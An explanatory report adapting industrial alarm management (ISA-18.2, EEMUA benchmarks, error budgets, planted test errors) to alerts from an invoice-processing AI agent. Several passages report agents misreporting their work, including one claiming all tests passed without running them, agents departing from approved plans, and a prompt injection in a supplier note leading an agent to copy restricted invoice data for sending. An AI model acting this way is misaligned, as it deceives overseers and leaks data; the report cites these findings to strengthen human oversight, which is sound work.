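ISA-18.2, a standard for alarms in process plants, defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response" (quoted in Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization*). exida's *Alarm Management* explains that the signal must be meant for the operator, not for an engineer or manager, and must indicate a problem, not a normal state such as a closed valve.

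By this definition, the alert about the recently expired purchase order is not an alarm, because it needs no response. An approval prompt before every payment is not an alarm either, since nearly all the payments are normal.

### Alarm rationalisation

Plants apply the definition through alarm rationalisation, in which a team reviews alarms one at a time. According to exida, the team records each alarm's cause, priority and trigger limit, the consequence of ignoring it, the corrective action and the time available. If nobody can name an action, the team removes the alarm, though the system can still log the event.

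An alarm that comes too late is useless, so HSE advises plants to set alarms early enough for operators to finish responding before the situation gets worse. Other alarms call for a response so predictable that the plant should have automated it.

Teams usually set an alarm's priority by combining the harm from ignoring it with the time left to prevent that harm. VanCamp's *Alarm Management By the Numbers* advises them to consider only the direct consequence, because assuming that every later safeguard will fail too makes far too many alarms critical. At the invoice company, the direct consequence of a wrong ledger account is a €15 correction. Further mistakes could lead to false accounts and a fine, but ranking the alert by that outcome would give it the same priority as a payment to a thief.

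People often disagree about which alarms need action. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, had qualified operators run a simulated plant and sort each alarm into one of five categories, from "action" to "nuisance". Thirteen operators rated the same 28 alarms. For one alarm, two chose "action", three "check", three "noted" and five "little use". Their agreement across the whole set was 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

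Atkinson wanted to test the questionnaire, which gave operators little guidance on how to use the categories. But the result is also a good reason to decide in advance what to do about each alarm, rather than leave it to whoever is on duty.

A full review takes a lot of staff time. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) accepts that existing plants may start with "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and unnecessarily. At one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms accounted for 85% of alarm activity, and one went off 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average alarm rate by 26%.

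The IChemE Safety Centre also suggests replaying the past month or year of alarms to see how the proposed changes would have affected them. A team that runs agents should include known errors in this replay and list any that would no longer have triggered an alert.

### How many alarms a person can handle

The best-known benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide that the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association first published in 1999. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes the guide's original advice. The goal in steady operation was less than one alarm per ten minutes. Two in ten minutes were manageable, and five would probably demand too much of the operator. In the first ten minutes after a process upset, fewer than ten alarms were manageable and more than 20 were hard to cope with.

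The guide also recommends that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. The Energy Institute compared the benchmarks with average figures for four groups of industries:

| Measure | EEMUA benchmark | Industry averages |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 900 to 2,000 |
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 | 5 to 9 |
| Peak alarms per ten minutes | 10 | 180 to 350 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | 25%, 40%, 35% |

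Other surveys found lower rates. In one study of 37 operator consoles that Chemical Processing cites, the average was 2.3 alarms per ten minutes.

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them. By the usual definition, a flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. According to the IChemE Safety Centre, the target is less than 1% of the time in a flood. In the final minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the rate that defines a flood.

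The fourth edition of EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024) still has tables for the split of alarms by priority, the long-term average alarm rate and the rate after a major upset. Operations Engineer's *EEMUA releases guidance on industrial alarm systems* (2024) describes the changes in this edition, which are a new structure, terms that match the latest standards and material on remote sites. An agent that runs overnight is like a remote site in that nobody is at a desk to receive an alert.

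The benchmarks are based more on experience than on experiments. VanCamp, a member of the ISA-18.2 committee, writes that they largely reflect the practice of the companies that helped draft the guides and need more research. Atkinson traces much of EEMUA 191 to a plant survey that HSE published in the 1990s.

Researchers at Louisiana State University later used a pipeline simulator to test how people respond to different alarm rates. Students responded as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one, but more slowly at 20. Professional operators then worked for an hour at rates of 15 to 30 per ten minutes. They averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 at the highest, where a backlog developed. They kept up with the more important alarms by spending less time on low-priority ones.

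The two specialists who describe these tests in Chemical Processing consider the benchmarks conservative. *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (2015) also found a difference at 20 alarms in ten minutes, and it recommends no more than one a minute. These results support the limit of ten after an upset. They don't show whether one per ten minutes is right for steady operation, because the professionals had no other work during the test. They also don't show how many false alarms people will tolerate.

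With its original model and no filtering, the invoice agent produces 293 alerts in an eight-hour day, or about six every ten minutes. That is above the rate that EEMUA considered too demanding, and far above the clerk's limit of 50 a day, or about one every ten minutes. The second check and the agent's repairs reduce the number of alerts to 24 a day, or one every 20 minutes.

However, the benchmarks are for operators who must respond to alarms as they arrive because the plant keeps running. The IChemE Safety Centre says other industries need to adjust them. An invoice clerk can leave most alerts in a queue, so the company should compare the number of times the clerk is interrupted with the benchmarks, and judge the queue by whether the clerk can finish it.

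### Pages, tickets and logs

O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE*, which describes how Google's site reliability engineers work, allows monitoring systems only three kinds of output. An alert means someone must act immediately. A ticket means someone must act, but a delay of a few days will do no damage. A log entry is a record that nobody reads unless something else prompts them to.

Engineers call this kind of urgent alert a page. By Google's definitions, most of the invoice agent's alerts should be tickets, because a clerk has to deal with them but not immediately.

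Google's *Alerting on SLOs* also offers a way to avoid paging someone about every failure. A team first sets a target, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, the failures the team has decided to accept. The burn rate measures how quickly failures use up this budget. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

As a starting point, Google recommends paging someone when failures use 2% of the error budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and opening a ticket when they use 10% in three days. The burn rate for each rule is the share of the budget used, multiplied by the budget period and divided by the time window. With a 720-hour budget period, using 2% in one hour is a burn rate of 14.4. A total outage exceeds that rate within a minute, while a small but persistent problem leads to a ticket.

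Google adds a second time window to each rule, about one-twelfth as long as the first. The page goes out only if failures exceed the limit in both windows, so paging stops soon after the problem ends.

### An error budget for agent runs

For a fleet of agents, a failure could be any run that needs a person. After filtering, about 24 of the invoice company's 200 daily runs need the clerk, or 12%, assuming one alert per run. Suppose the company decides to accept 15%. Over 30 days and 6,000 runs, its budget is 900 runs. With eight-hour days, Google's starting points become:

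| Time in operation | Runs in that time | Runs that normally need the clerk | Runs that trigger a response | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25 | 3 | 18 | Page |
| 6 hours | 150 | 18 | 45 | Page |
| 3 days | 600 | 72 | 90 | Ticket |

These messages should go to the engineer who maintains the agent. If 18 of 25 invoices in an hour need help, the cause is probably a broken database or a faulty update, which the clerk can't fix.

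An error budget works well for common, minor failures but badly for rare, serious ones. If the company tolerated wrong payments in 0.1% of runs, its budget would be six wrong payments a month, and each one would use 17% of it. Google describes the same problem for services with little traffic. With a 99.9% target and ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget.

Google's remedies include pooling related services, sending artificial requests and accepting a lower target. None of these helps if each failure matters. Google notes that a company may want to investigate every failed high-value request, but that an alert after the failure comes too late. The invoice company therefore needs a separate check before it sends each payment.

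Pooling can also hide a local problem. If a supplier changed its invoice layout and all five of its daily invoices began to need the clerk, the three-day count would rise from about 72 to 85, which is still too low to trigger a ticket.

### Choosing a response for each agent alert

The invoice company can start by asking what happens if nobody acts on an alert. If no harm results, the check should only write to a log. Otherwise, the company estimates the cost of the error and works out whether, and until when, someone can reverse it. Correcting a wrong ledger account is easy until the company closes its books for the month, whereas a bank transfer may become impossible to recover soon after the company sends it.

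The workflow should stop the whole run if later steps depend on the one in doubt. If the agent picks the wrong supplier, for example, the steps that follow are probably wasted. If only one action is risky, the workflow can pause that action and let the rest continue, so the agent can file an invoice while its payment waits. If someone can easily correct the error later, the run can finish while the alert waits in a queue.

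Pausing an action often makes the alert less urgent. Once a payment is on hold, the clerk has until its due date to respond, rather than only until the next transfer.

An alert should page someone when harm is already under way and software cannot stop it. For example, if the bank confirms a payment to the wrong account, someone may be able to recover the money by calling quickly. If the harm would be complete before anyone could respond, software has to block the action beforehand.

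Every alert needs one named owner who can take the required action. Otherwise everyone may assume it is someone else's job, as the physician in the Swedish study warned. Google's engineers avoid this by taking turns on call, which *On-Call* defines as being available for a set period to respond with appropriate urgency. A clerk can own alerts about invoices, but an engineer should own those about the agent itself.

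The owner also needs a deadline, which is the latest time they can start the action and still finish it before the harm occurs. Suppose the company sends payments at 16:00, and confirming new bank details can take two hours because the supplier has to call back. The clerk must then start by 14:00. If the alert arrives after that, the workflow should move the payment to the next day.

With these deadlines, the clerk could handle the 24 daily alerts in two sessions, at 10:00 and 13:30, starting each with any alerts about changed bank details. Each session would take about 36 minutes, and no alert would interrupt the clerk's other work.

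### Four invoice checks

A rationalisation table for four of the agent's checks might look like this:

| Check | Likely cause | If nobody acts | Action | Time available | Response | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines do not add up to the total | Agent misread a figure | Wrong payment, costing about €300 | Compare the figures with the original invoice | Until the payment is due | Stop the run and queue the alert | Run stays stopped; supervisor takes over the next day |
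| Bank details differ from the supplier's record | New bank account or fraud | Company may lose the whole payment | Call the supplier on the number already on file | Until the payment is due, less two hours for the call | Pause the payment and put the alert first in the queue | Payment stays on hold; supervisor takes over the next day |
| Second model chooses a different ledger account | Unclear type of purchase | €15 correction later | Choose the account | Until the month's books close | Finish the run and queue the alert for a weekly review | Agent's choice stands, with a note in the log |
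| Purchase order expired less than 30 days ago | Late invoice | No harm | None | – | Log only | – |

None of these four checks needs to page anyone. The last one no longer produces alerts, and the company should consider turning off the ledger check's alerts too if fewer than 10% of them are real, the threshold calculated earlier for a €15 error.

Under EEMUA's priority split, about 19 of the clerk's 24 daily alerts would be low priority, four medium and one high. If two of the alerts concern bank details and only those are high priority, the high-priority share is 8%, which is close enough to EEMUA's split. If the company gave high priority to every alert that affected a payment, the label would soon be as uninformative as it was at Milford Haven.

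The bank-details alert deserves extra care because it guards against the largest loss. British guidance on hazardous plants has a similar category, "highly managed alarms", which includes alarms that a plant relies on to reduce the risk of a major accident. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says these alarms should have additional requirements for documentation, training, maintenance and testing.

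Even a well-managed alarm should not be the last defence. According to Human Factors 101, HSE recommended after Milford Haven that a plant's safety should not ultimately depend on an operator's response to an alarm. The invoice company meets this standard while the payment is on hold, because the hold works even if the clerk never opens the alert. But the hold doesn't protect the company if the clerk releases the payment without calling the supplier.

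### When nobody answers

The cost rule for alert thresholds can also set the default for unanswered alerts, with the cost of holding a correct invoice replacing the cost of a false alarm. If holding a correct invoice costs €30 and an error costs €300, the workflow should hold the invoice when more than about 9% of unanswered alerts are real. After filtering, 90% of the original model's alerts and 46% of the better model's are real, so holding is clearly the right default for both.

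Without filtering, only 4.5% of the better model's alerts are correct. Holding every flagged payment would cost more than releasing them all, unless someone reviewed them. A company that cannot staff this review should make its alerts more accurate before letting them block payments.

The cost of holding a payment can also grow. If late fees and an angry supplier raise it to €100 after two weeks, the threshold rises to 25%, so the workflow should pass the alert to a second person well before then. Changed bank details need a separate rule, because the possible loss is the whole payment rather than the average €300. The payment should stay on hold until someone confirms the new details, however long that takes.

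Whenever a default lets an action go ahead, it hides a failure that would otherwise have been visible. The workflow should record each of these cases and report the total to the person responsible for the queue.

Stopping is not always safe either. Suppose the agent marks an invoice as paid and then stops before sending the payment. The supplier gets no money, and the company's books show nothing wrong. The workflow should complete both steps or undo both, and run its checks before the first one.

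Agents that run overnight need a default action for every alert, because a person may not respond for hours. If the agent handles invoices, the company can usually leave affected payments on hold until morning. The company needs someone on call at night only if the agent can do damage that software can't stop and that would be harder to repair by morning.

### Failures that nobody foresaw

A team can plan responses only to failures it has imagined, so rationalisation that removes every alert without a planned action may remove the only sign of a new kind of failure. In Wu's study, for instance, a personal assistant turned error messages into news of a nonexistent crisis, a failure few people would have thought to include in a table beforehand.

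Some software engineers go further and argue that a page should always require thought, because software should handle any problem that has a scripted solution. This is compatible with the plants' rule that every alarm needs a defined response, because the response can be to contain the problem and investigate. For example, "Hold the payment and read the original invoice" is a clear instruction even if nobody knows what the clerk will find.

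A team can therefore keep a few general alerts for unexpected problems. The error budget already provides one, because it counts runs that need help whatever the cause. But it misses runs that go wrong without triggering a check. For example, a supplier might send a credit note, which reduces what the company owes, and the agent might pay it as an invoice. The ordinary checks would pass because the lines add up and the supplier is correct. A check that compares each document with the supplier's earlier ones might flag the credit note as different.

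Most alerts from such a check would be false, so the company should limit their number. It could send the clerk the three most unusual invoices each day. Reviewing them at three minutes each would cost €4.50 a day, so the check would pay for itself if it caught one €300 error about every 67 days.

Keeping every alarm would be a poor defence against unexpected failures. The Energy Institute warns that operators who face as few as ten alarms a minute in an emergency quickly abandon the alarm list and try to solve the problem without it. A log keeps the same information without interrupting anyone. After a failure that no check covered, engineers can search the log for early signs and add a check for any that would have given someone time to act.

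## What should an alert tell the person who receives it?

An alert should let the recipient quickly check whether it is correct. People who can compare an alarm with the underlying data ignore far fewer alarms, even when nine in ten are false. A model's explanations are less dependable because they can make a wrong result look right.

### Letting people check an alarm

Many students in the simulated chemical plant ignored alarms they could not check. Manzey and colleagues then ran three more experiments in which students could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. The predictive values again ranged from 0.1 to 0.9.

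Experiment 2 had 80 students, and each check took about eight seconds and interrupted the student's sums. Checking was still the most common response to an alarm at every predictive value up to 0.7. Only two of the 32 students in the groups with predictive values of 0.1 and 0.3 ignored more than half of their alarms in the second block.

In Experiment 3, a check required a second reading, so it took about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked slightly less often, but the pattern stayed the same. Only three ignored more than 80% of alarms.

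In experiment 4, another 60 students had a third task, changing coolant by opening and closing valves in order. Students in the 0.1 group now ignored most alarms, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. At 0.7, students mostly acted on alarms without checking them. In experiment 2, that had been the most common response only at 0.9.

Competing work therefore mattered more than the effort of each check. Only 4.5% of the better invoice model's unfiltered alerts are real, a lower share than in any of these groups, so a busy clerk might ignore many of them even with the evidence one click away.

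Students also completed fewer orders when they could check alarms, averaging 60.5 at predictive values of 0.5 and below, compared with 74.7 when they couldn't check. They still checked alarms at a predictive value of 0.1, even though checking an alarm instead of ignoring it gained 0.4 points on average, while eight seconds of sums earned about 1.1 points at the first experiment's pace.

Participants were less careful with alarms that were usually right. When 90% of alarms were right, they often accepted the 10% risk of reworking a good container, but when only 10% were right, they rarely accepted the same risk of passing a bad one. Günzler and Manzey's *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* describes the same tendency to tolerate a little uncertainty when following an alarm but not when contradicting it. As a result, students in experiment 2 made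 the right decision on 98% of alarms when 10% were right, but on only 87% when 90% were right. After filtering, 90% of the original invoice model's alerts are real, so the clerk may start changing correct figures.

Making alerts easy to verify matters as much as keeping the false alarm rate low. Under the rule that weighs the effort of a check against the benefit of catching an error, halving the effort helps as much as doubling the share of alerts that are correct.

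Suppose that showing the evidence inside the alert cuts the clerk's check from three minutes to 30 seconds, or from €1.50 to €0.25. For a €15 ledger error, the threshold falls from 10% to 1.7%. The clerk could also check 300 alerts instead of 50 in the available two and a half hours, more than the 293 a day the original model produces without filtering. Real checks will sometimes take longer because an invoice image can be illegible, whereas the image shown to the students was always enough to decide.

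### Alerts that state how likely they are to be true

Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey (2015) describe access to evidence and likelihood alarms as two kinds of extra information that can counter the cry-wolf effect. A likelihood alarm applies several thresholds to one risk score, so that a score above the lowest threshold produces a warning and a score above a higher one produces an alarm. The number of alerts stays the same, but the recipient can see which are more likely to be real.

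In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested this on 44 students, who used the same simulated plant and had no way to check the alerts. Each system raised 68 alerts per 100 containers, 29 of them real. The last two columns are estimates that assume students chose at random among alerts of the same colour.

| System | Alerts and share that were real | Alerts answered | Real faults repaired | Unnecessary repairs |
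|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alert level | 68 red (43%) | 38 | 16 | 22 |
| Two alert levels | 16 red (88%), 52 yellow (29%) | 16 red, 12 yellow | 17 | 11 |
| Three alert levels | 16 red (88%), 18 amber (50%), 34 yellow (18%) | 16 red, 12 amber, 1 yellow | 20 | 9 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with each added level because they made fewer unnecessary repairs. The number of missed faults did not differ significantly between the systems.

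Students treated yellow alerts almost like the green light for a good container, although 18% of yellow alerts were real. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that students may have mentally reduced the system to two states, in which case one stricter threshold could have worked as well as three levels. They cite an earlier experiment in which a stricter threshold made people comply more without increasing the total number of misses.

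Levels are also misleading if the score behind them is not calibrated, so the invoice company should base its levels on its own labelled alerts. In the earlier threshold example, 70% of alerts with scores of 80 or more were real, compared with 15% of those from 60 to 79 and 4% of those from 40 to 59. An alert in the top group could read "About 7 in 10 alerts like this are real". The clerk would probably neglect the 4% group, even though those alerts are worth checking when a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. The company could reserve time for that group or make its alerts quicker to check.

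### What a good alert contains

An alert has to include evidence from more than the agent's last step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals. Malicious instructions in a supplier's note lead it to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a person who sees only the request cannot spot the problem.

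The researchers had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Exact action, user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
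| The same facts, with the consequence stated and linked to the evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence had an estimated benefit of 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this is uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Unsafe requests were also far more common in the study than agent errors normally are.

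Many real approval prompts leave out the consequences of an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found 31 in which approval prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends making it clear whether an action can be reversed.

An alert should also show what the agent could not find. In one task from *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people asked an agent to compare the cost of aquarium tickets and annual passes. In six of 12 attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six people noticed.

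For the invoice on which the agent read €1,840 as €1,340, a poor alert would be:

> Validation failed at step 14. A discrepancy was detected while processing this invoice. Please review and approve to continue.

The clerk has to open the invoice, work out what the check tested and guess what "approve" will do. A good alert for the same error would contain:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Expected | Invoice lines add up to the stated total of €3,260 |
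| Found | Copied lines add up to €2,760, which is €500 too little |
| Evidence | Image of each invoice line and the total, beside the copied figures: €1,340, €960, €460 and €3,260 |
| Already tried | Agent reread the lines twice and got the same figures |
| If nobody acts | Run stays stopped and the supplier is not paid; payment is due in six days |
| Decision needed | Correct a copied figure, or confirm that all four match the invoice and ask the supplier for a new one |

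The good alert doesn't identify the wrong line, because the sum shows only that at least one figure is wrong. The clerk can find the error by comparing four numbers with four images. The alert has no general "approve" button, so the clerk has to choose what to do about the discrepancy.

### Should a model write the explanation?

Software can fill in every row of that table from its own records. A model could instead write an explanation, such as "The €500 difference is consistent with a delivery charge included only in the total." This sounds reasonable but is wrong, and a clerk who believed it might record a charge that doesn't exist and leave the misread line uncorrected.

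Experiments suggest this risk is real. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. People were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes similar research in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions, while clickable sources helped people tell them apart.

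Showing people a model's answers can have the same effect, even without an explanation. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's top two answers to 122 questions on which it had low confidence. Their accuracy rose well above the baseline on the 46 questions the model had answered correctly, but did not meaningfully improve on the 76 it had answered incorrectly. Giving people parts of the problem to solve, without showing them the model's answers, avoided this imbalance.

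The form of an explanation matters too. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 people looked for mistakes in worked solutions to school maths problems. Those who read plain text detected 73.5% of errors, while those who could step through a diagram of the same reasoning detected 85.6% and were about seven seconds faster per question. But 90% of the solutions in the researchers' collection contained an error, so readers had more reason to be suspicious than a clerk whose alerts are mostly false.

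Explanations of an agent's process can be especially persuasive. In the second study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 people judged whether an agent's answers were correct. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often said the process had seemed reasonable. The sample was small and the displays were used for different tasks, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

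An agent's own account of its work can also leave out most of what happened. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared agents' final reports with their action logs in 5,115 coding sessions. The average report referred to about one action in eleven. The more an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had searched the test files but never run them.

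The "already tried" row should therefore come from the log, not from the agent's description. A model can still help find the relevant clause in a 40-page contract, provided the alert shows the clause itself. If a model writes a summary, each claim should link to its evidence. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead reviewers, and propose testing whether people catch deliberately wrong summaries.

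The order of information can also help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers sometimes record their own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. The clerk could type the amount from the invoice image before the software shows the agent's figure. This takes a few extra seconds, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may dislike such steps, so the company could reserve them for large payments.

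### One action, a plan or a batch?

Even a well-written alert about one action can miss a problem that spans several. The clerk might approve two payments that each look correct without noticing that both are for the same bill. A list of the day's payments, sorted by supplier and amount, would put the two side by side. The clerk still couldn't catch the misread €1,340 from that list, because it doesn't show the original invoice.

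Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together. This reduces interruptions, but one careless click can approve every item. A batch of 40 supplier name changes should therefore exclude any changes to bank details, which should go in a separate alert.

Asking a person to approve a plan lets them object before the agent does any work, and Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions. But the agent may not follow the plan. In the 2,646 sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a plan with the log, agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the planned steps. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code later when it had departed from the plan, so many of these departures were probably harmless. Still, an agent may go on to do things that the person who approved its plan never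 approved.

Asking reviewers to question a plan's assumptions might help, but *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) did not find a uniform benefit across participants and tasks.

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats previewing a plan and confirming a step as separate safeguards, and recommends confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. The invoice company could approve the agent's procedure once, review related low-stakes changes in batches and confirm each change of bank details separately. Before every payment, software should compare the amount and account number with those the clerk approved, and request approval again if either has changed.

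## How can a team tell that its alerts are being ignored?

An ignored alert and a properly checked false alarm can look the same in a log, because in both cases someone closes the alert and nothing else happens. Usage figures can still show that people have changed how they work, but to find out whether people are catching errors, a team has to compare their decisions with the right answers. It can do this by rechecking closed alerts or by planting known errors.

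### What the usual measures can show

| Measure | What it can reveal | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value of each check | Checks that waste people's time | The labels come from someone who closes alerts unread |
| Share of alerts that led to action | Alerts that people see no reason to act on | The team has removed harmless alerts |
| Time to first response | Queues that nobody watches | Someone opens the alert but doesn't deal with it |
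| Time spent reading | A sudden drop in care | The alert has become easier to check |
| Approval rate | A change in one person's habits | Someone treats it as a measure of accuracy |
| Muted checks and blanket allow-rules | Alerts that people no longer want | The muting was justified |

A check's predictive value shows whether its alerts deserve attention, but it doesn't measure whether people are ignoring them. If a clerk closes every alert as false and the company uses those closures as labels, a good check will seem worthless. A colleague should therefore relabel a random sample of closed alerts.

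The share of alerts that led to action depends on what counts as action. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes a week in 2009 when Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a program that looks for mistakes in code. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%.

The share of alerts that people address can also rise without any change in how they treat important ones. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, nurses and nursing assistants in a simulator addressed 69% of 18 alarms with the default settings and 87% of 11 with tailored ones. Both sets contained the same eight actionable alarms. The results would be close to these figures if staff addressed all eight and just under half of the others under both settings. A team should therefore track responses to alerts about real errors separately.

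*Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, from Amazon, adds that the share of warnings that lead to a fix exposes poor rules well but favours warnings that are easy or important to fix. At the invoice company, alerts about misread totals would score better than alerts about ambiguous supplier names, even if both were equally accurate.

A problem can remain unsolved even when someone responds to the alert quickly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the delays from the agent's action to the alert, from the alert to the review, and from the review to the remedy. In one OpenAI incident it cites, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. The invoice clerk works through the queue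 twice a day, so the company should measure how many alerts the clerk resolves before their deadlines.

Slow responses can also mean that people are overloaded. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that reviewers who handle 50 cases a week, about as many as Anthropic's staff review, would need years to clear 5,000 alerts from one incident, although they might speed up in an emergency.

### Reading time and confidence

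In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed one. Some of the extra time probably went on fixing the defect. People who caught defects also spent a larger share of their time without typing, perhaps because they were reading, so counting clicks or keystrokes would not have helped to identify them.

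A quick review is not necessarily a careless one, as Jarmak points out. If the company puts the evidence inside the alert, reading time should fall from three minutes to 30 seconds. The company should therefore compare reading times only for the same person, type of alert and display. If reading times drop across all alerts when the display hasn't changed, the company should investigate.

Asking people how confident they are doesn't help much, because Dissanayake and colleagues found that people were almost equally confident whether they had caught the defect or missed it. Asking how thoroughly they checked worked better, but only when the researchers compared each person's answers with that same person's other answers. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed another rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, on a five-point scale, for the one they caught.

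### Telling careful clerks from careless ones

As with Claude Code users, a 97% approval rate fits both careful and careless review, so the company also needs to look at what its clerks refuse. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 payments, 30 of which are wrong:

| | Careful clerk | Careless clerk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments refused | 28 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Correct payments refused | 2 of 970 | 29 of 970 |
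| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Share of refusals that were right | 93% | 3% |

A colleague could tell the clerks apart by checking the 30 payments that each refused. If most of a clerk's refusals were correct, that shows the clerk is reading. To estimate how many wrong payments the clerk approved, the colleague would also need to check a sample of approvals or plant some errors.

### Muting as a warning sign

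A team can easily count how many checks people have muted, and a rising count often shows that they find the alerts useless. Muting can also hide a fault in the check. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) reports that a Google style checker for C++ was also examining files in Objective-C, a different programming language. The Objective-C developers had hidden all of its results. Once Google stopped letting individuals filter results, developers reported the fault and Google fixed it.

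Google still lets whole projects turn checks on or off, so everyone on a project sees the same warnings. The invoice company could similarly make muting a team decision and require a written reason. It should also count the alerts each mute suppresses, because one broad rule can hide more alerts than 50 narrow ones.

### Planting known errors

A planted test error is a known fault that a team inserts into an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch it. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers was a one-off test of this kind. A team can also plant errors continuously, as US airports do.

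*Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes how airport X-ray machines add images of guns or explosives to pictures of passengers' bags. The Transportation Security Administration uses these images to measure screeners' performance, keep them attentive and give them practice with items they rarely see. Airport security directors review the results monthly, and screeners who fall below a secret target must take more training.

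Collecting the results can be harder than planting the images. GAO found that some airports had not sent complete results to the national database in any year it examined, partly because of incompatible software. This made it harder for TSA to use the results to improve training.

Pistillo and colleagues note a similar practice in medicine, where US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. They recommend such tests for people who review AI agents at the companies developing them. They write that no company has published such a test for the staff who review alerts from its monitors.

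The invoice company could copy an old invoice, change €1,840 to €1,340 in the agent's output and let the run continue. This tests the check, the filter and the clerk together. If the check catches 95% of such errors, the filter passes on 90% of those and the clerk corrects 80% of the ones that reach them, the system catches about 68%. The company should record which step missed each planted error, because a clerk can't correct an error if the filter removed the alert.

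The test should also include alerts that the company knows are false. Otherwise, a clerk who changed a figure after every alert would get a perfect score.

### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose the company wants to know whether a clerk catches 80% of errors or only 60%. If it plants ten errors, a clerk who catches 60% on average would still catch eight or more about 17% of the time.

With 40 errors, the company could set the pass mark at 29 caught. A clerk who catches 60% of errors would pass by luck about 7% of the time, and one who catches 80% would fail about 9% of the time. Comparing two periods requires more errors because both catch rates are uncertain. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need about 82 errors in each period.

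All of these errors have to reach the clerk. Sending 40 at two a day takes four weeks. They add about 8% to the clerk's 24 daily alerts and take two hours of work in total, which costs €60. Several clerks could share the test and finish sooner, but the result would apply to the group as a whole, so one person who catches almost nothing could go unnoticed.

### The costs and risks of planted errors

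Reviewers may learn to recognise the tests, for example by old dates or familiar amounts on the invoices. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate real performance, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. A clerk might also dismiss a real error as a test. The company can check for this by comparing the catch rate for planted errors with the rate for real errors that audits find later. If the clerk catches 85% of planted errors but only 55% of real ones, the tests are too easy or too obvious.

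The planted errors should also resemble those most likely to cause harm. GAO reported in 2019 that one of the two TSA offices that run undercover tests chose its scenarios largely by professional judgement, so TSA had limited assurance that it was testing the most likely threats. The invoice company could base its planted errors on mistakes that have already led to wrong payments.

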